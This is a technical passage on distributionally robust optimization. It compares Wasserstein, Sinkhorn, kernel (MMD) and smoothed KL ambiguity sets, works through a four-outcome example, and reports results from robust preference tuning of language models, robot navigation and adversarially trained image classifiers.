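A kernel density estimate spreads out the training points before the adversary acts. A transport distance lets the adversary move the points itself, within a limit on how far. Total variation and KL(p̂‖q) also allow some probability outside the sample, but their values don't depend on how far that probability is from the data.

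### The Wasserstein distance

There are many ways to turn p̂ into q by moving probability. Each is a transport plan γ, a joint distribution over pairs (z, z′) in which z follows q and z′ follows p̂. The Wasserstein distance is the average distance moved under the cheapest plan:

W₁(q, p̂) = min over γ of E_γ[ d(z, z′) ]

The modeller chooses the distance d between outcomes. A common variant, W₂, averages the squared distance and then takes the square root.

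In the four-outcome example, let the distance d between two outcomes be the difference between their numbers. We can turn p̂ = (0.50, 0.25, 0.25, 0) into p by moving 0.05 from outcome 0 to outcome 3 and another 0.05 from outcome 2 to outcome 3. Multiplying each amount moved by its distance and adding the results gives 0.05 × 3 + 0.05 × 1 = 0.20. No other plan gives a smaller total, so W₁(p̂, p) = 0.20.

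The formula contains no density ratio, so the distance can stay finite when p puts probability where p̂ is zero. It is finite even for continuous data, as long as outcomes have a finite average distance from some fixed point. For example, if p is uniform between 0 and 1 and the sample is the single point 0.5, the distance is 0.25. For 100 random points, it is typically about 0.03. KL(p‖p̂) is infinite in both cases.

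In a Wasserstein ball of radius 0.20, the adversary raises the expected loss most by moving probability from outcome 2 to outcome 3, which adds 8 per unit of distance. Moving it from outcome 1 to outcome 3 adds only 4.5. The worst case is therefore 0.75 + 0.2 × 8 = 2.35, which is above the true expected loss of 1.65. The smallest KL(p̂‖q) ball that contains p gave a tighter bound of 1.74. But if outcome 3 were instead outcome 100, still with a loss of 10, the KL(p̂‖q) ball would allow it the same probability, while the Wasserstein ball would allow it at most 0.2/98, or about 0.002.

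Moving probability also helps when a model fits its training data perfectly. For the model with losses of 0, 0, 0 and 10, a reweighting adversary can't raise the expected loss above 0, because the point with loss 10 isn't in the training sample. A Wasserstein adversary with radius 0.20 can raise it to 2. The true expected loss is 1.

### The dual form and adversarial training

Each training example z_i has probability 1/n, and the adversary chooses a distribution q_i for where that probability goes. Its problem is to

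maximise (1/n) Σ E_{q_i}[ℓ(z)] subject to (1/n) Σ E_{q_i}[d(z, z_i)] ≤ ρ

Give the distance limit a multiplier λ. For fixed λ, the choice for one example no longer affects the others, and sending all of an example's probability to its best destination is at least as good as spreading it out. This gives the dual form:

worst case = min over λ ≥ 0 of { λρ + (1/n) Σ max over z of [ ℓ(z) − λ d(z, z_i) ] }

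Gao and Kleywegt prove this formula for very general outcomes and reference distributions. In the example, the best λ is 8. The training examples at 0 and 1 stay where they are. The one at 2 contributes 2 if it stays and 10 − 8 = 2 if it moves to outcome 3. The total is 8 × 0.2 + (0 + 0 + 1 + 2)/4 = 2.35, as before.

Because of this tie, the adversary can split the example at 2, moving four fifths of that example's probability and leaving the rest. Gao and Kleywegt show that, in general, if a worst-case distribution exists, there is one that moves each training example to a single point, except that it may split one example between two. It therefore uses at most n + 1 points.

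The inner maximum is a search for a nearby input on which the model does badly. As Kuhn and colleagues point out, this links DRO to adversarial training, in which a model trains on inputs perturbed to mislead it. Adversarial training usually sets the same maximum perturbation for every input, whereas a Wasserstein adversary has one budget for the whole sample, so it can move a few examples a long way and leave the others unchanged.

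*TPO* (Jian and Yang, 2026) applies this approach to direct preference optimization (DPO), which trains language models on preference pairs. It fixes λ in advance because optimising it at every step would be too slow. For each prompt, it takes a few gradient steps that change the prompt's numerical representation to raise the loss, then updates the model on the changed prompts.

### An example with images

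KL can also rank distributions badly when every divergence is finite. Gao and Kleywegt illustrate this with a photograph from a device that loses contrast, making dark pixels lighter and light pixels darker. They compare the grey-level histogram of the observed image with the histograms of the true image and a pathological image that is too dark to show much detail.

| Distance from the observed image | True image | Pathological image |
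|---|---|---|
| KL | 5.05 | 2.33 |
| Wasserstein (W₁) | 30.7 | 84.0 |

Any KL ball large enough to contain the true image also contains the pathological one, so the decision must allow for an image that the device would not have turned into the observed one. A Wasserstein ball with a radius between 30.7 and 84.0 contains the true image but not the pathological one.

KL compares the share of pixels at each grey level with the share at the same level in the other image. Unlike the Wasserstein distance, it doesn't account for level 100 being closer to level 101 than to level 200. The Wasserstein distance suits this example better because the blurring of contrast moves pixels along the grey scale, by 30.7 levels on average. If the device had instead dropped a random half of the dark pixels, reweighting would describe the error better.

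### How large the radius has to be

Mohajerin Esfahani and Kuhn (2017), in *Data-driven distributionally robust optimization using the Wasserstein metric*, give a radius at which the ball contains p with probability at least 1 − β. If p has light tails and n is large enough, it is

ρ = ( log(c₁/β) / (c₂ n) )^(1/max(d, 2))

where d is the dimension of the data (d = 2 needs a slightly different formula) and the constants c₁ and c₂ depend on d and on the tails. Above two dimensions, the radius shrinks like n^(−1/d). Halving it in 10 dimensions takes 2¹⁰ = 1,024 times as much data.

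A better proof can't remove this rate, because most of a high-dimensional space is far from any training point. Suppose p is uniform on a 10-dimensional unit cube. Wherever we put 1,000 training points, a new draw from p is on average at least 0.4 away from the nearest one. With a million points, the average is still at least 0.2. Turning p̂ into p therefore means moving probability at least that far on average.

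Mohajerin Esfahani and Kuhn themselves advise against using this radius in practice, because its constants are larger than necessary, its formula doesn't depend on which sample was drawn, and the worst case can be a valid upper bound even when the ball doesn't contain p. They recommend choosing the radius by cross-validation or by resampling the data.

Other researchers have proved guarantees for radii that shrink like 1/√n in any dimension. Fang, Cheng and colleagues, in *Distributionally Robust Optimization via Targeted Integral Probability Metrics for General Data Processes*, review several of these results. One requires the ball to contain only some distribution with the same best decision as p. Another covers linear models such as logistic regression. If the adversary can move inputs but not change labels, the robust objective for logistic regression is

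average training loss + ρ‖θ‖

where the norm ‖θ‖ depends on the choice of d. Robust training is then ordinary training with a penalty on large parameters, so the guarantee doesn't require p̂ to be close to p everywhere. For more general losses, Rui Gao obtained a similar rate by bounding how much the loss varies, under an extra assumption about p.

Fang and colleagues propose a set that constrains only the losses that matter for the decision. It contains every distribution q that satisfies E_q[ℓ_θ] ≤ E_p̂[ℓ_θ] + r for all θ and a limit on the second moment. The radius r can shrink like 1/√n, up to logarithmic factors, even for some heavy-tailed or dependent data. The worst-case loss over this set exceeds the average training loss by at most r, so with such a small r the set protects against sampling error but not against a substantial change in the data distribution.

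A modeller who wants protection against shifts of a fixed size doesn't need the ball around p̂ to contain p. As with f-divergences, the dual form uses the data only through a sample average, so the same plug-in argument applies. For a fixed model with bounded loss, the worst case around p̂ approaches the worst case around p at a rate of about 1/√n.

### Choosing the distance and finding the worst point

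How well the Wasserstein distance works depends on the distance d between examples. If d adds up the differences between pixels, a photograph is far from a slightly shifted copy of itself. For text, two sentences that differ only in the word "not" may be close in spelling but opposite in meaning. *Mathematical Programming in Machine Learning and Artificial Intelligence* lists among the limitations of robust DPO that the transport cost may not match human judgements of similarity.

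Whether the worst case is finite also depends on how fast the loss grows. Mohajerin Esfahani and Kuhn give an example in which all the data are at 0 and the loss is z². With a W₁ radius of ρ, the adversary can move a probability of ρ/t to the point t. This adds (ρ/t) × t² = ρt to the expected loss, which grows without limit as t increases. The W₁ worst case is therefore infinite at every positive radius, just as it can be under KL(p̂‖q). Limiting W₂ instead would keep it finite, because W₂ weights the probability moved by the squared distance, which grows as fast as the loss.

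Jumps in the loss cause a different problem. If the loss is 0 at z = 0 and 1 for all z > 0, the worst case is 1 at any positive radius, because an arbitrarily small move away from 0 is enough to reach a loss of 1. The 0–1 loss has such a jump at the decision boundary.

Finding the worst point for each example can also be hard. *Sinkhorn Distributionally Robust Optimization* (Wang, Gao and Xie, 2021) lists the cases that researchers can solve efficiently, which include a finite list of outcomes, losses that are the maximum of a few concave functions of the data, and certain linear models. Smooth losses are also manageable if λ is large, which corresponds to a small radius. For example, if the cost is half the squared distance and no second derivative of the loss exceeds S, then ℓ(z) − (λ/2)‖z − z_i‖² is concave whenever λ > S, so gradient ascent finds its maximum.

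These cases do not include neural networks with larger radii. For those, gradient ascent may stop at a local maximum, which makes the computed worst case too low.

### Labels for moved inputs and values for unvisited states

Like synthetic inputs, moved inputs need labels. Jian and Yang set an infinite distance between examples with different pairs of responses, so every changed prompt keeps its original responses and the preference between them. Keeping the preference is reasonable if the prompt still means the same thing. If the change turns a request for a short answer into a request for a long one, the preferred response may change, and the model then trains on a wrong label.

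The problem is hard to check in their method because the adversary changes the prompt's numerical representation, which may no longer correspond to any sentence a person could read and label. A small radius reduces the risk but also limits the shifts the model can be trained to handle.

A similar problem arises in reinforcement learning, where an agent's actions move it from state to state and the ambiguity set contains alternative transition probabilities. If the adversary can send the agent to a state it never visits in training, the worst case depends on how well the agent would do from there, and the training data contain no information about that.

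*Distributionally Robust Reinforcement Learning with Interactive Data Collection* (2024) calls this problem the curse of support shift. It constructs two environments, each with two states and two actions, with a total variation ball of radius ρ around the transition probabilities. Any algorithm that learns only by acting in the training environment can fall short of the best robust policy by a total of order ρK over K episodes, so the average shortfall per episode doesn't vanish however long training lasts. The problem need not arise if a simulator can start the agent in any state. It also disappears if the ball is defined by KL divergence with the adversary's distribution as the first argument, but only because such a ball excludes transitions that never occur in training.

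### Sinkhorn sets and a reference measure

The worst-case distribution for a Wasserstein ball around p̂ sits on at most n + 1 points, even if p is continuous. Wang and colleagues argue that such a distribution is unrealistic and may make decisions too cautious. They replace the Wasserstein distance with the Sinkhorn distance:

min over γ of { E_γ[ d(z, z′) ] + ε · KL(γ ‖ ν × p̂) }

Here ν is a reference measure that the modeller chooses, ν × p̂ pairs independent draws from ν and p̂, and ε > 0 sets the strength of the extra term. When ν is continuous, this term heavily penalizes sending an example's probability to a single point, so the adversary spreads that probability out.

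For a fixed λ, the adversary now solves the following problem for each training example:

maximise E_{q_i}[ ℓ(z) − λ d(z, z_i) ] − λε · KL(q_i‖ν)

This has the same form as the penalised KL problem, so the solution is again exponential. The density of q_i with respect to ν is proportional to

e^{ (ℓ(z) − λ d(z, z_i)) / (λε) }

In the four-outcome example with a uniform ν, λ = 8 and ε = 0.25, the training example at 2 stays there with probability 49.7%, moves to outcome 3 with probability 49.7%, and moves to outcome 0 or 1 with probability 0.6%. *Sinkhorn Ambiguity Sets for Distributionally Robust Control* (2026) explains that the solution approaches the Wasserstein one as ε decreases and approaches ν as ε increases.

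Every distribution in a Sinkhorn ball must be absolutely continuous with respect to ν. This condition is harmless because the modeller chooses ν and knows its density. Wang and colleagues suggest a uniform or Gaussian measure over the whole space for continuous data and the counting measure for discrete data. Either can cover every outcome that p might produce. The adversary is again restricted to the training points only if the modeller sets ν equal to p̂.

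If d is half the squared distance, the factor e^{−d(z, z_i)/ε} is a Gaussian bump around the training example. The Sinkhorn adversary therefore resembles one that reweights a kernel density estimate. But each bump keeps a total weight of 1/n, so the adversary can shift probability within a bump but can't make one training example count more than another. This explains why, as Wang and colleagues show, KL-based DRO around a kernel density estimate gives an upper bound on their dual objective.

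Sinkhorn sets are also easier to compute with, because an average over random draws from each bump replaces the search for the worst point. Taking the logarithm of that average biases the gradient estimates, but Wang and colleagues give an algorithm that handles the bias and works for a much wider range of losses. They report that Sinkhorn sets gave better results than Wasserstein and KL sets on stock-ordering, portfolio and image-classification problems.

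If ν is continuous, the Sinkhorn ball excludes p̂ and, at a small radius, can be empty. Zhang and Wang (2026), in *Contextual Distributionally Robust Optimization with Causal and Continuous Structure*, derive the exact condition under which a related set is empty. A continuous worst-case distribution may still be implausible. For example, a Gaussian centered on a photograph produces mostly noisy copies of it, not photographs of other scenes.

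### Kernel distances

Another way to compare two distributions is to compare a function's average under each. Fang and colleagues explain that many distances are the largest difference between these averages over a class of functions. If the class contains all functions that change by at most 1 per unit of distance, the distance is W₁. If it contains the functions of norm at most 1 in a space defined by a kernel, the distance is the maximum mean discrepancy (MMD).

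A kernel k(z, z′) measures the similarity of two outcomes. A common choice is the Gaussian kernel, e^{−‖z − z′‖²/2}, which is 1 for identical outcomes and close to 0 for distant ones. The MMD is then

MMD(q, p̂)² = E[k(z, z̃)] − 2E[k(z, w)] + E[k(w, w̃)]

where z and z̃ are independent draws from q, and w and w̃ are independent draws from p̂. The formula needs only draws from each distribution, so p̂ can replace p in it without making anything infinite.

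In the four-outcome example, the MMD between p̂ and p with this kernel is 0.097. The worst-case expected loss at that radius is 1.79, which is closer to the true expected loss of 1.65 than the Wasserstein bound of 2.35 is.

MMD balls also avoid the n^(−1/d) rate. For a Gaussian kernel, the expected squared MMD between p̂ and p is at most 1/n in every dimension, so the radius needed to cover p shrinks like 1/√n.

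The tradeoff for this rate is that the Gaussian kernel hardly distinguishes between large and very large distances. Moving a probability of δ to any point, however distant, adds at most √2 × δ to the MMD. An adversary with radius r can therefore always put a probability of r/√2 on the worst possible outcome. If losses have no upper limit, the worst case is infinite, as it is for KL(p̂‖q). A narrow kernel in high dimensions worsens this problem, since nearly every pair of different examples then has a similarity close to zero.

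To compute the worst case, we can look for a function f in the kernel's space and a constant f₀ such that f₀ + f(z) ≥ ℓ(z) for every possible outcome z. Then every q in the ball satisfies

E_q[ℓ] ≤ f₀ + (1/n) Σ f(z_i) + r‖f‖

and the modeller minimises the right-hand side. The inequality has to hold at every outcome, including those far from the data, which is difficult to guarantee for images or text.

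### Restricting the adversary to a generator

All these balls contain distributions that are within the allowed distance but don't preserve the structure of the data. If the data are people's walking paths, for example, moving each position slightly can produce paths that no one would walk.

*Generative Distributionally Robust Optimization* deals with this by requiring the adversary to be a generative model. The reference is another generative model, fitted in advance. The method limits the distance between the two with a corrected version of the Sinkhorn distance:

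S(q, c) = OT(q, c) − ½ OT(q, q) − ½ OT(c, c)

Here c is the reference model's distribution, and OT is the Sinkhorn distance with the two distributions it compares as reference measures. The two subtracted terms make S zero when q equals c.

S can be estimated from generated samples alone, so neither model has to supply a probability or a density. P-DRO, by contrast, needs exact probabilities, and Wen and Yang's method needs a reconstruction loss on training data. The reference can be a closed system that only returns samples, but the adversary must be trainable by gradient steps.

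In one experiment, a robot had to cross a space with pedestrians. SocialGAN, a published model of walking behaviour, generated possible future paths from the pedestrians' past movements. The robot planned its route against these paths, and the researchers then checked the route against the paths the pedestrians actually took. They chose 200 tasks in which a straight route had a substantial predicted risk of collision.

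| Method | Collisions | Near misses | Goals reached |
|---|---|---|---|
| No adversary | 22 | 106 | 200 |
| Reweighting generated paths (KL) | 14 | 90 | 200 |
| Moving generated paths (W₂) | 34 | 72 | 142 |
| Generator as adversary | 11 | 55 | 195 |

The generator had the fewest collisions, but its lead over KL reweighting was only 3 in 200, which could be chance. Its advantage in near misses was much clearer. Free movement did worst on collisions even though it kept the robot furthest from pedestrians on average. The researchers think that moving the paths directly made them unrealistic, so the robot took long detours to avoid movements that never happened.

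On real sales data, the generator's advantage was smaller. The researchers chose daily orders for 20 products, and the average cost was 1,203 with a generator as the adversary, 1,213 with W₂, 1,230 without an adversary and 1,459 with KL.

Restricting the adversary protects only against shifts that the generator can produce. If neither model can generate a child running into the road, the set won't include that case at any radius. Finding the worst generator is also a nonconcave problem, so gradient steps may miss it.

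### Preference tuning of language models

Preference data are an extreme case of the absolute continuity problem. Each pair of responses usually has one recorded preference, so p̂ gives the recorded label probability 1 and the opposite label probability 0. A ball defined by KL(q‖p̂) around that label distribution contains only that distribution, whatever its radius, so the adversary cannot give the opposite label any probability.

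Jian and Yang avoid this by giving each change of label a cost of 1. Let m be the margin, which measures how much more the model favours the preferred response than a fixed reference model does. The ordinary DPO loss is log(1 + e^(−m)). If the adversary may flip the label with a probability of up to α, the worst-case loss becomes

log(1 + e^(−m)) + α · max(m, 0)

The ordinary loss keeps falling as m grows, which pushes the model towards greater confidence. For α below one half, the robust loss is smallest at m = log((1 − α)/α). At α = 0.05 this is 2.94, where the model gives the recorded preference a probability of 95%.

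*Wasserstein Distributionally Robust Regret Optimization for Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2026) applies the same idea to a learned reward model. Its reference distribution puts all its probability on the learned rewards, so a KL ball with the adversary's distribution as the first argument would contain only the reference distribution. A Wasserstein ball also contains distributions that put probability on slightly different rewards.

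For shifts in the preference data as a whole, both kinds of set are possible. *Robust LLM Alignment via Distributionally Robust Direct Preference Optimization* compares them. Its KL version uses the exponential weights from ordinary KL-based DRO. Its Wasserstein version doesn't search for worst-case inputs. It uses an approximation for small radii, which adds a penalty to the average loss:

ρ · √( (1/n) Σ ‖∇_z ℓ(z_i)‖² )

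The gradient here measures how quickly the loss changes when the input moves, so the penalty favours models whose loss changes little near the training examples.

The researchers trained three Llama models. For each prompt, they generated ten responses, scored them with a reward model, and used the best and worst as a preference pair. The table shows scores on IFEval, a test of how well models follow instructions. A range means they tried two settings.

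| Model size | Ordinary DPO | Wasserstein | KL |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 billion parameters | 0.48 | 0.49–0.52 | 0.53–0.56 |
| 3 billion | 0.55 | 0.62 | 0.74 |
| 8 billion | 0.62 | not run | 0.72–0.75 |

KL reweighting did better than the Wasserstein penalty at the two model sizes where the researchers tried both. It also needed less computing power, and the researchers left out the Wasserstein version of the largest model because they didn't have enough. On most of the other five benchmarks, the differences were small. The KL version of the largest model did much better in mathematics, scoring 0.22 to 0.24 compared with 0.03, but worse on a test of multistep reasoning, scoring 0.34 to 0.36 compared with 0.44.

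The size of KL's lead over ordinary DPO is uncertain. Jian and Yang trained the same 8-billion-parameter model with ordinary DPO on preferences from the same reward model, and it scored 75.4% on IFEval, matching the best KL result in the table. Their prompts and training length may have differed, but part of KL's apparent gain could come from a weak DPO baseline.

Their own tests of the Wasserstein penalty gave mixed results. They used a dataset of short emotional texts and changed the mix of topics, the wording of the prompts and the preferences, first separately and then together. With all three changes, the penalty raised average accuracy from 82.6% to 84.2% for a small Qwen model but lowered it from 87.4% to 86.7% for a Llama model. For the Llama model, it improved worst-group accuracy only when the researchers replaced words in the prompts with synonyms, and then by 0.4 points. Of these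 changes, replacing words with synonyms is the closest to a small movement of the input. The comparison didn't include KL reweighting.

In theory, neither set needs much more data than ordinary training does. The original analysis showed only that the error in the robust parameters shrinks like n^(−1/4), which means halving it would take 16 times the data. Sahu and Wells (2025), in *Online Distributionally Robust LLM Alignment via Regression to Relative Reward*, improve the rate to n^(−1/2) for both sets, the same as for ordinary training. These results assume a simplified model with a fixed number of parameters, and data that cover all the relevant directions. The error is the distance to the best robust model at the same radius, so the results don't show that the radius is large enough for the shift that users will cause.

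## Can reweighting and moving be combined in one set?

Real data often have both the wrong proportions, which reweighting can correct, and small shifts in the outcomes, which moving can correct. An ambiguity set can allow for both if the adversary moves the training examples a short distance and then changes their probabilities.

### Moving the sample before measuring the divergence

Liu and colleagues build such a set from what they call a smoothed f-divergence. Let p̂′ be any distribution within a Wasserstein distance ε of the sample. For KL, the smoothed divergence of an adversary q is the smallest divergence from any such p̂′:

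D_ε(p̂, q) = min { KL(p̂′‖q) : W₁(p̂, p̂′) ≤ ε }

The ambiguity set contains every q with D_ε(p̂, q) ≤ r. At ε = 0 it is the KL(p̂‖q) ball, and at r = 0 it is a Wasserstein ball. When ε and r are both positive, the set contains both balls because the adversary can skip either step.

The set can also contain continuous distributions. Suppose p is uniform between 0 and 1 and the sample is {0.25, 0.75}, so KL(p̂‖p) is infinite. Spreading each training point evenly over an interval of width 0.25, centered on the point, moves probability by 0.0625 on average. The result has a density, and its divergence from p is log 2 ≈ 0.693. Intervals of width 0.5 turn the sample into p itself and move probability by 0.125 on average. The smoothed divergence of p is therefore at most log 2 at ε = 0.0625 and zero at ε = 0.125.

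In the four-outcome example, allowing a little movement greatly reduces the KL radius needed to include p. For each ε, the table gives the smallest r for which the set contains p and the resulting worst-case expected loss.

| Transport distance ε | Smallest r that includes p | Worst case |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.108 | 1.74 |
| 0.05 | 0.018 | 1.65 |
| 0.10 | 0.005 | 1.86 |
| 0.20 | 0 | 2.35 |

At ε = 0.05, the best move shifts 5% of the probability from outcome 2 to outcome 3. The KL step then needs to raise outcome 3 only from 5% to 10%, rather than from zero. The worst-case expected loss is almost exactly the true expected loss of 1.65, and lower than with either step alone. But finding this combination required knowing p.

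### The inflated loss

The problem is easier to compute if we replace the Wasserstein distance with the Lévy–Prokhorov distance. Two distributions are within Lévy–Prokhorov distance ε of each other if we can turn one into the other while moving at most a fraction ε of the probability mass farther than ε.

Bennouna and Van Parys (2022), in *Holistic Robust Data-Driven Decisions*, give these two limits separate parameters. Their adversary may move every example by up to ε, which represents measurement noise, and may move a share α of the examples anywhere, which represents corrupted records. A KL radius r allows for sampling error. They call the combination holistic robustness.

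The worst case takes three steps to compute:

1. Replace the loss on each training example with its inflated loss, the largest loss at any outcome within ε of that example.
2. Find the share α of examples with the lowest inflated losses, and replace their losses with ℓ_max, the highest loss on any possible outcome.
3. Apply the usual KL(p̂‖q) formula to the resulting losses ℓ′₁, …, ℓ′_n:

worst case = min over a ≥ ℓ_max of { a − e^(−r) · exp( (1/n) Σ log(a − ℓ′_i) ) }

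If α = 0, the second step disappears, leaving an ordinary KL problem with inflated losses. Liu and colleagues show that the same idea works for other f-divergences. With Wasserstein smoothing, the examples share one transport budget, so a multiplier determines how far each one moves.

Inflation can be severe. In the four-outcome example, setting ε to 1 raises the losses on the sample {0, 0, 1, 2} from 0, 0, 1 and 2 to 1, 1, 2 and 10. The last loss rises so much because outcome 3, which has a loss of 10, is one step from outcome 2. The average loss rises from 0.75 to 3.5 before the KL step begins.

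For some models, the inflated loss has a simple formula. In linear regression with absolute error and noisy inputs, it is |θ·x − y| + ε‖θ‖, so guarding against noise alone adds a standard penalty on large parameters. For a neural network, computing the inflated loss requires finding the largest loss near an example, which is the same hard search as in adversarial training.

The second step handles corruption in the opposite way to DORO, which discards the highest-loss examples. The adversary treats the lowest-loss examples as fakes that replaced the worst outcomes. Bennouna and Van Parys argue that discarding outliers is sound only if the modeller can assume something about p, such as bounded variance, and they make no such assumption.

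### What the guarantee repairs, and its price

For Lévy–Prokhorov smoothing, Liu and colleagues prove that the probability of failure is at most

(8/ε)^C · e^(−rn)

where failure means that the true expected loss exceeds the worst case for at least one decision. C is the number of balls of radius ε/2 needed to cover all possible outcomes. The bound resembles the one for a finite list of outcomes, except that it counts balls instead of outcomes. It holds because the smoothed set contains p with high probability, even when p is continuous.

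Combining reweighting and moving restores the guarantee that a KL(p̂‖q) ball loses when the same sample is used to choose the decision. In the counterexample with the loss x² sin(ξ/x), the decisions for which the KL ball failed had troughs much narrower than ε, so every training example can now reach a peak. The guarantee requires a mild continuity condition on the loss but doesn't limit the number or complexity of loss functions. Instead, the possible outcomes must lie in a closed and bounded region, and the bound depends on that region's size.

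The drawback is substantial even in one dimension. Suppose outcomes lie between 0 and 1 and there are 1,000 training examples. The table gives the radius r that guarantees a failure probability of at most 1%. The last column gives the maximum probability the adversary can then put on a single outcome far from all the training examples.

| ε | Balls C | Radius r | Largest probability on a new outcome |
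|---|---|---|---|
| 0.02 | 50 | 0.304 | 32% |
| 0.05 | 20 | 0.106 | 21% |
| 0.1 | 10 | 0.048 | 22% |
| 0.2 | 5 | 0.023 | 29% |

A small ε requires a large r, while a large ε lets the adversary move more probability directly. Even the best of these choices guards against an unseen outcome that has a 21% probability, although 1,000 draws would almost certainly have included an outcome that likely. The formula is therefore too loose for choosing the radii in practice.

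The bound gets much worse in higher dimensions because covering the space takes more balls. At ε = 0.1, covering a unit square takes at least 128 balls, and covering a 10-dimensional unit cube takes at least 4 trillion. With r = 0.1, the bound for the cube is vacuous unless there are more than 10¹⁴ examples. Smoothing removes the dependence on model complexity, but high-dimensional data are still a problem, as they are for Wasserstein coverage.

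### In what sense is the set the smallest possible?

For a finite list of outcomes, the KL(p̂‖q) ball of radius r is the smallest closed, convex set whose failure probability stays below about e^(−rn). Liu and colleagues show that for continuous data, any such set must still contain this ball, even if the decision is fixed in advance. The smoothed set shrinks to this ball as ε approaches zero, so for small ε it is only slightly larger than a valid set has to be.

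At any fixed ε, however, the smoothed set isn't the smallest valid set, because a smaller ε gives a smaller set that is also valid for large enough n. The limit at ε = 0 may be invalid, as the counterexample shows. Liu and colleagues warn that if the family of losses is very complex, the worst case may change sharply as ε becomes small.

The lower limit also excludes every set that only reweights the sample. Suppose only an outcome with probability 0.01 has a positive loss. This outcome is missing from 37% of samples of 100 draws, and the worst case over reweightings is then 0. A guarantee with r = 0.1 would allow a failure probability of only about e^(−10), or 0.005%. If the outcome is rarer, the probability of missing it falls even more slowly as n grows, so no positive rate holds for every p. Lam's smaller sets avoid this objection only because they are designed for a fixed confidence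 level, such as 95%, in large samples.

Restricting the set to reweighting does no harm if the examples are moved first. Liu and colleagues show that, with Lévy–Prokhorov smoothing, the worst case is the same whether or not the second step requires absolute continuity with respect to the moved sample. This is because the first step can put some probability on the worst outcome, and reweighting can then increase that probability.

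### Reversing the two steps

The adversary could also change the probabilities first and move them afterwards:

KL(p̂‖p̂′) ≤ r, then W₁(p̂′, q) ≤ ε

The order of moving and reweighting depends on when the data were corrupted. Bennouna and Van Parys describe a case in which an attacker alters a clean sample drawn from p. To get back from the observed sample to p, we first undo the alterations by moving, then allow for sampling error by reweighting. If the attacker instead alters the data source before the sample is drawn, we allow for sampling error first and then undo the alterations.

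An attacker who has seen the sample can do more damage, and moving probability before the KL step generally gives the adversary more distributions to choose from than moving it afterwards. Suppose every training loss is 0, the highest possible loss is 1, the adversary may move 1% of the probability anywhere, and the KL radius r is 0.1. If the adversary moves probability first, the KL step can then increase the moved share, and the worst-case expected loss is 0.128. If it moves probability last, the KL step can put 9.5% on the worst outcome and the move adds 1 percentage point, so the worst-case expected loss is 0.105.

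The order also affects the guarantees. When moving comes first, Bennouna and Van Parys prove a bound that covers all decisions at once and holds at every sample size. When reweighting comes first, they prove only that the failure probability for each fixed decision falls at the same exponential rate in large samples. Covering many decisions then takes a further argument, such as a bound over a finite list. Neither order has a computational advantage, since Liu and colleagues find a similar dual form for both.

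### Adding the two distances instead

It may seem simpler to add the two measures of closeness. Shen, Su and colleagues (2026), in *On Over-Conservatism under Low-Probability Extreme Events*, do this for planning power systems. Their ambiguity set contains every q with

(1 − β) · W(q, p̂) + β · KL(q‖p̂) ≤ ρ

where β lies between 0 and 1. But this brings back the absolute continuity problem. The Wasserstein term can't be negative, so every q in the set satisfies KL(q‖p̂) ≤ ρ/β. This is finite for any positive β, however small, so q must put all its probability on the sample. Shen and colleagues prove this as their first lemma.

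The sum requires q to lie in both a Wasserstein ball and a KL ball around p̂. The smoothed set requires only that some p̂′ be close to p̂ in Wasserstein distance and that q be close to p̂′ in KL divergence. Because the divergence is measured from p̂′ rather than p̂, it can stay finite even when q includes outcomes that have zero probability under p̂.

Addition itself isn't the cause. Liu and colleagues consider a sum that keeps the intermediate distribution:

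min over p̂′ of { W₁(p̂, p̂′) + KL(p̂′‖q) } ≤ ρ

This set allows new outcomes. It is the union of the smoothed sets with ε + r = ρ, so the adversary can divide the budget ρ between moving and reweighting in any proportion. Reversing the KL term in Shen and colleagues' sum would help only with discrete data.

Shen and colleagues want the restriction because they are concerned that a Wasserstein adversary exaggerates rare disasters. In their example, electricity demand is 1, 1.5, 2 or 4, and a demand of 4 has a probability of 1%. With a radius of 0.15, a Wasserstein adversary can move a probability of 7.5% from 2 to 4, which raises the probability of 4 to 8.5%. The planner then builds three times as much extra capacity as without an adversary. With β = 0.97, Shen and colleagues report a probability of 4.79% for a demand of 4.

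That comparison overstates the effect of the KL term. The worst-case distribution they report has a weighted distance of only about 0.04 from the original, so the radius must have been smaller too. At a radius of 0.15, the same formula would allow the extreme event a probability of about 10%.

Their main experiments are fairer because they use resampled data to set both radii at the same 95% level. The experiments planned wind, solar and storage capacity for a five-node test network, and included one severe shortage of renewable power with a probability of 2.2%. The Wasserstein adversary raised this probability to 15.0%, and the combined one raised it to 7.5%. On later data, the combined plan cost 8.5% less on normal days, while unmet demand on extreme days was almost the same, at 165 megawatt-hours a day compared with 166.

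The restriction is reasonable here because the planners deliberately put a severe historical shortage into the reference distribution. It also reduces the adversary's problem to choosing a finite list of probabilities. But the plan offers no protection against a distribution that includes a worse shortage than any in the reference distribution.

### Robust overfitting in image classifiers

Adversarial training has its own form of overfitting. Accuracy on perturbed test images starts to fall, often soon after the first cut in the learning rate, even as performance on the training images keeps improving. Moving the training images doesn't account for the chance that the sample contains the wrong mix of images.

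*Provable Robust Overfitting Mitigation in Wasserstein Distributionally Robust Optimization* (Liu, Wang and colleagues, 2025) adds a KL step to address this. Its method, Statistically Robust Wasserstein DRO, uses the smoothed set in which moving comes before reweighting. At each training step, the algorithm perturbs a batch of images by gradient ascent, with a penalty on distance. It then finds the weights w_i that maximise the weighted loss, subject to KL(uniform‖w) ≤ γ, and updates the network. The weights cover only the perturbed images, so the algorithm leaves out the extra probability that the full set allows on other new images.

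They trained a ResNet-18 network for 200 passes through CIFAR-10 and CIFAR-100, two standard sets of small photographs with 10 and 100 classes. The perturbations changed each pixel value by about 8/255. They repeated each experiment three times. In the table, "final" is the accuracy on perturbed test images at the end of training, and "best" is the highest at any point during training.

| Method | CIFAR-10, clean | CIFAR-10, final | CIFAR-10, best | CIFAR-100, final | CIFAR-100, best |
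|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Adversarial training | 84.8% | 45.2% | 52.9% | 21.9% | 29.4% |
| Wasserstein only | 83.9% | 46.6% | 53.2% | 22.1% | 29.4% |
| Holistic robust training | 84.0% | 47.3% | 51.2% | 21.2% | 28.4% |
| Wasserstein with KL | 83.3% | 48.6% | 52.0% | 23.1% | 29.0% |

Adding the KL step to the Wasserstein method reduced the drop between best and final accuracy on CIFAR-10 from 6.6 points to 3.4. It raised the final accuracy by 2 points but lowered the best accuracy by 1.3 points. The pattern was the same with a larger network, where the final accuracy rose from 49.0% to 51.3% and the best accuracy fell from 55.8% to 53.9%.

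So a modeller who can identify the best stopping point gets a more robust classifier from the Wasserstein method alone. The combined method helps when training runs to the end. The "best" column is somewhat optimistic because its stopping points were chosen using the test images, but all four methods have this advantage.

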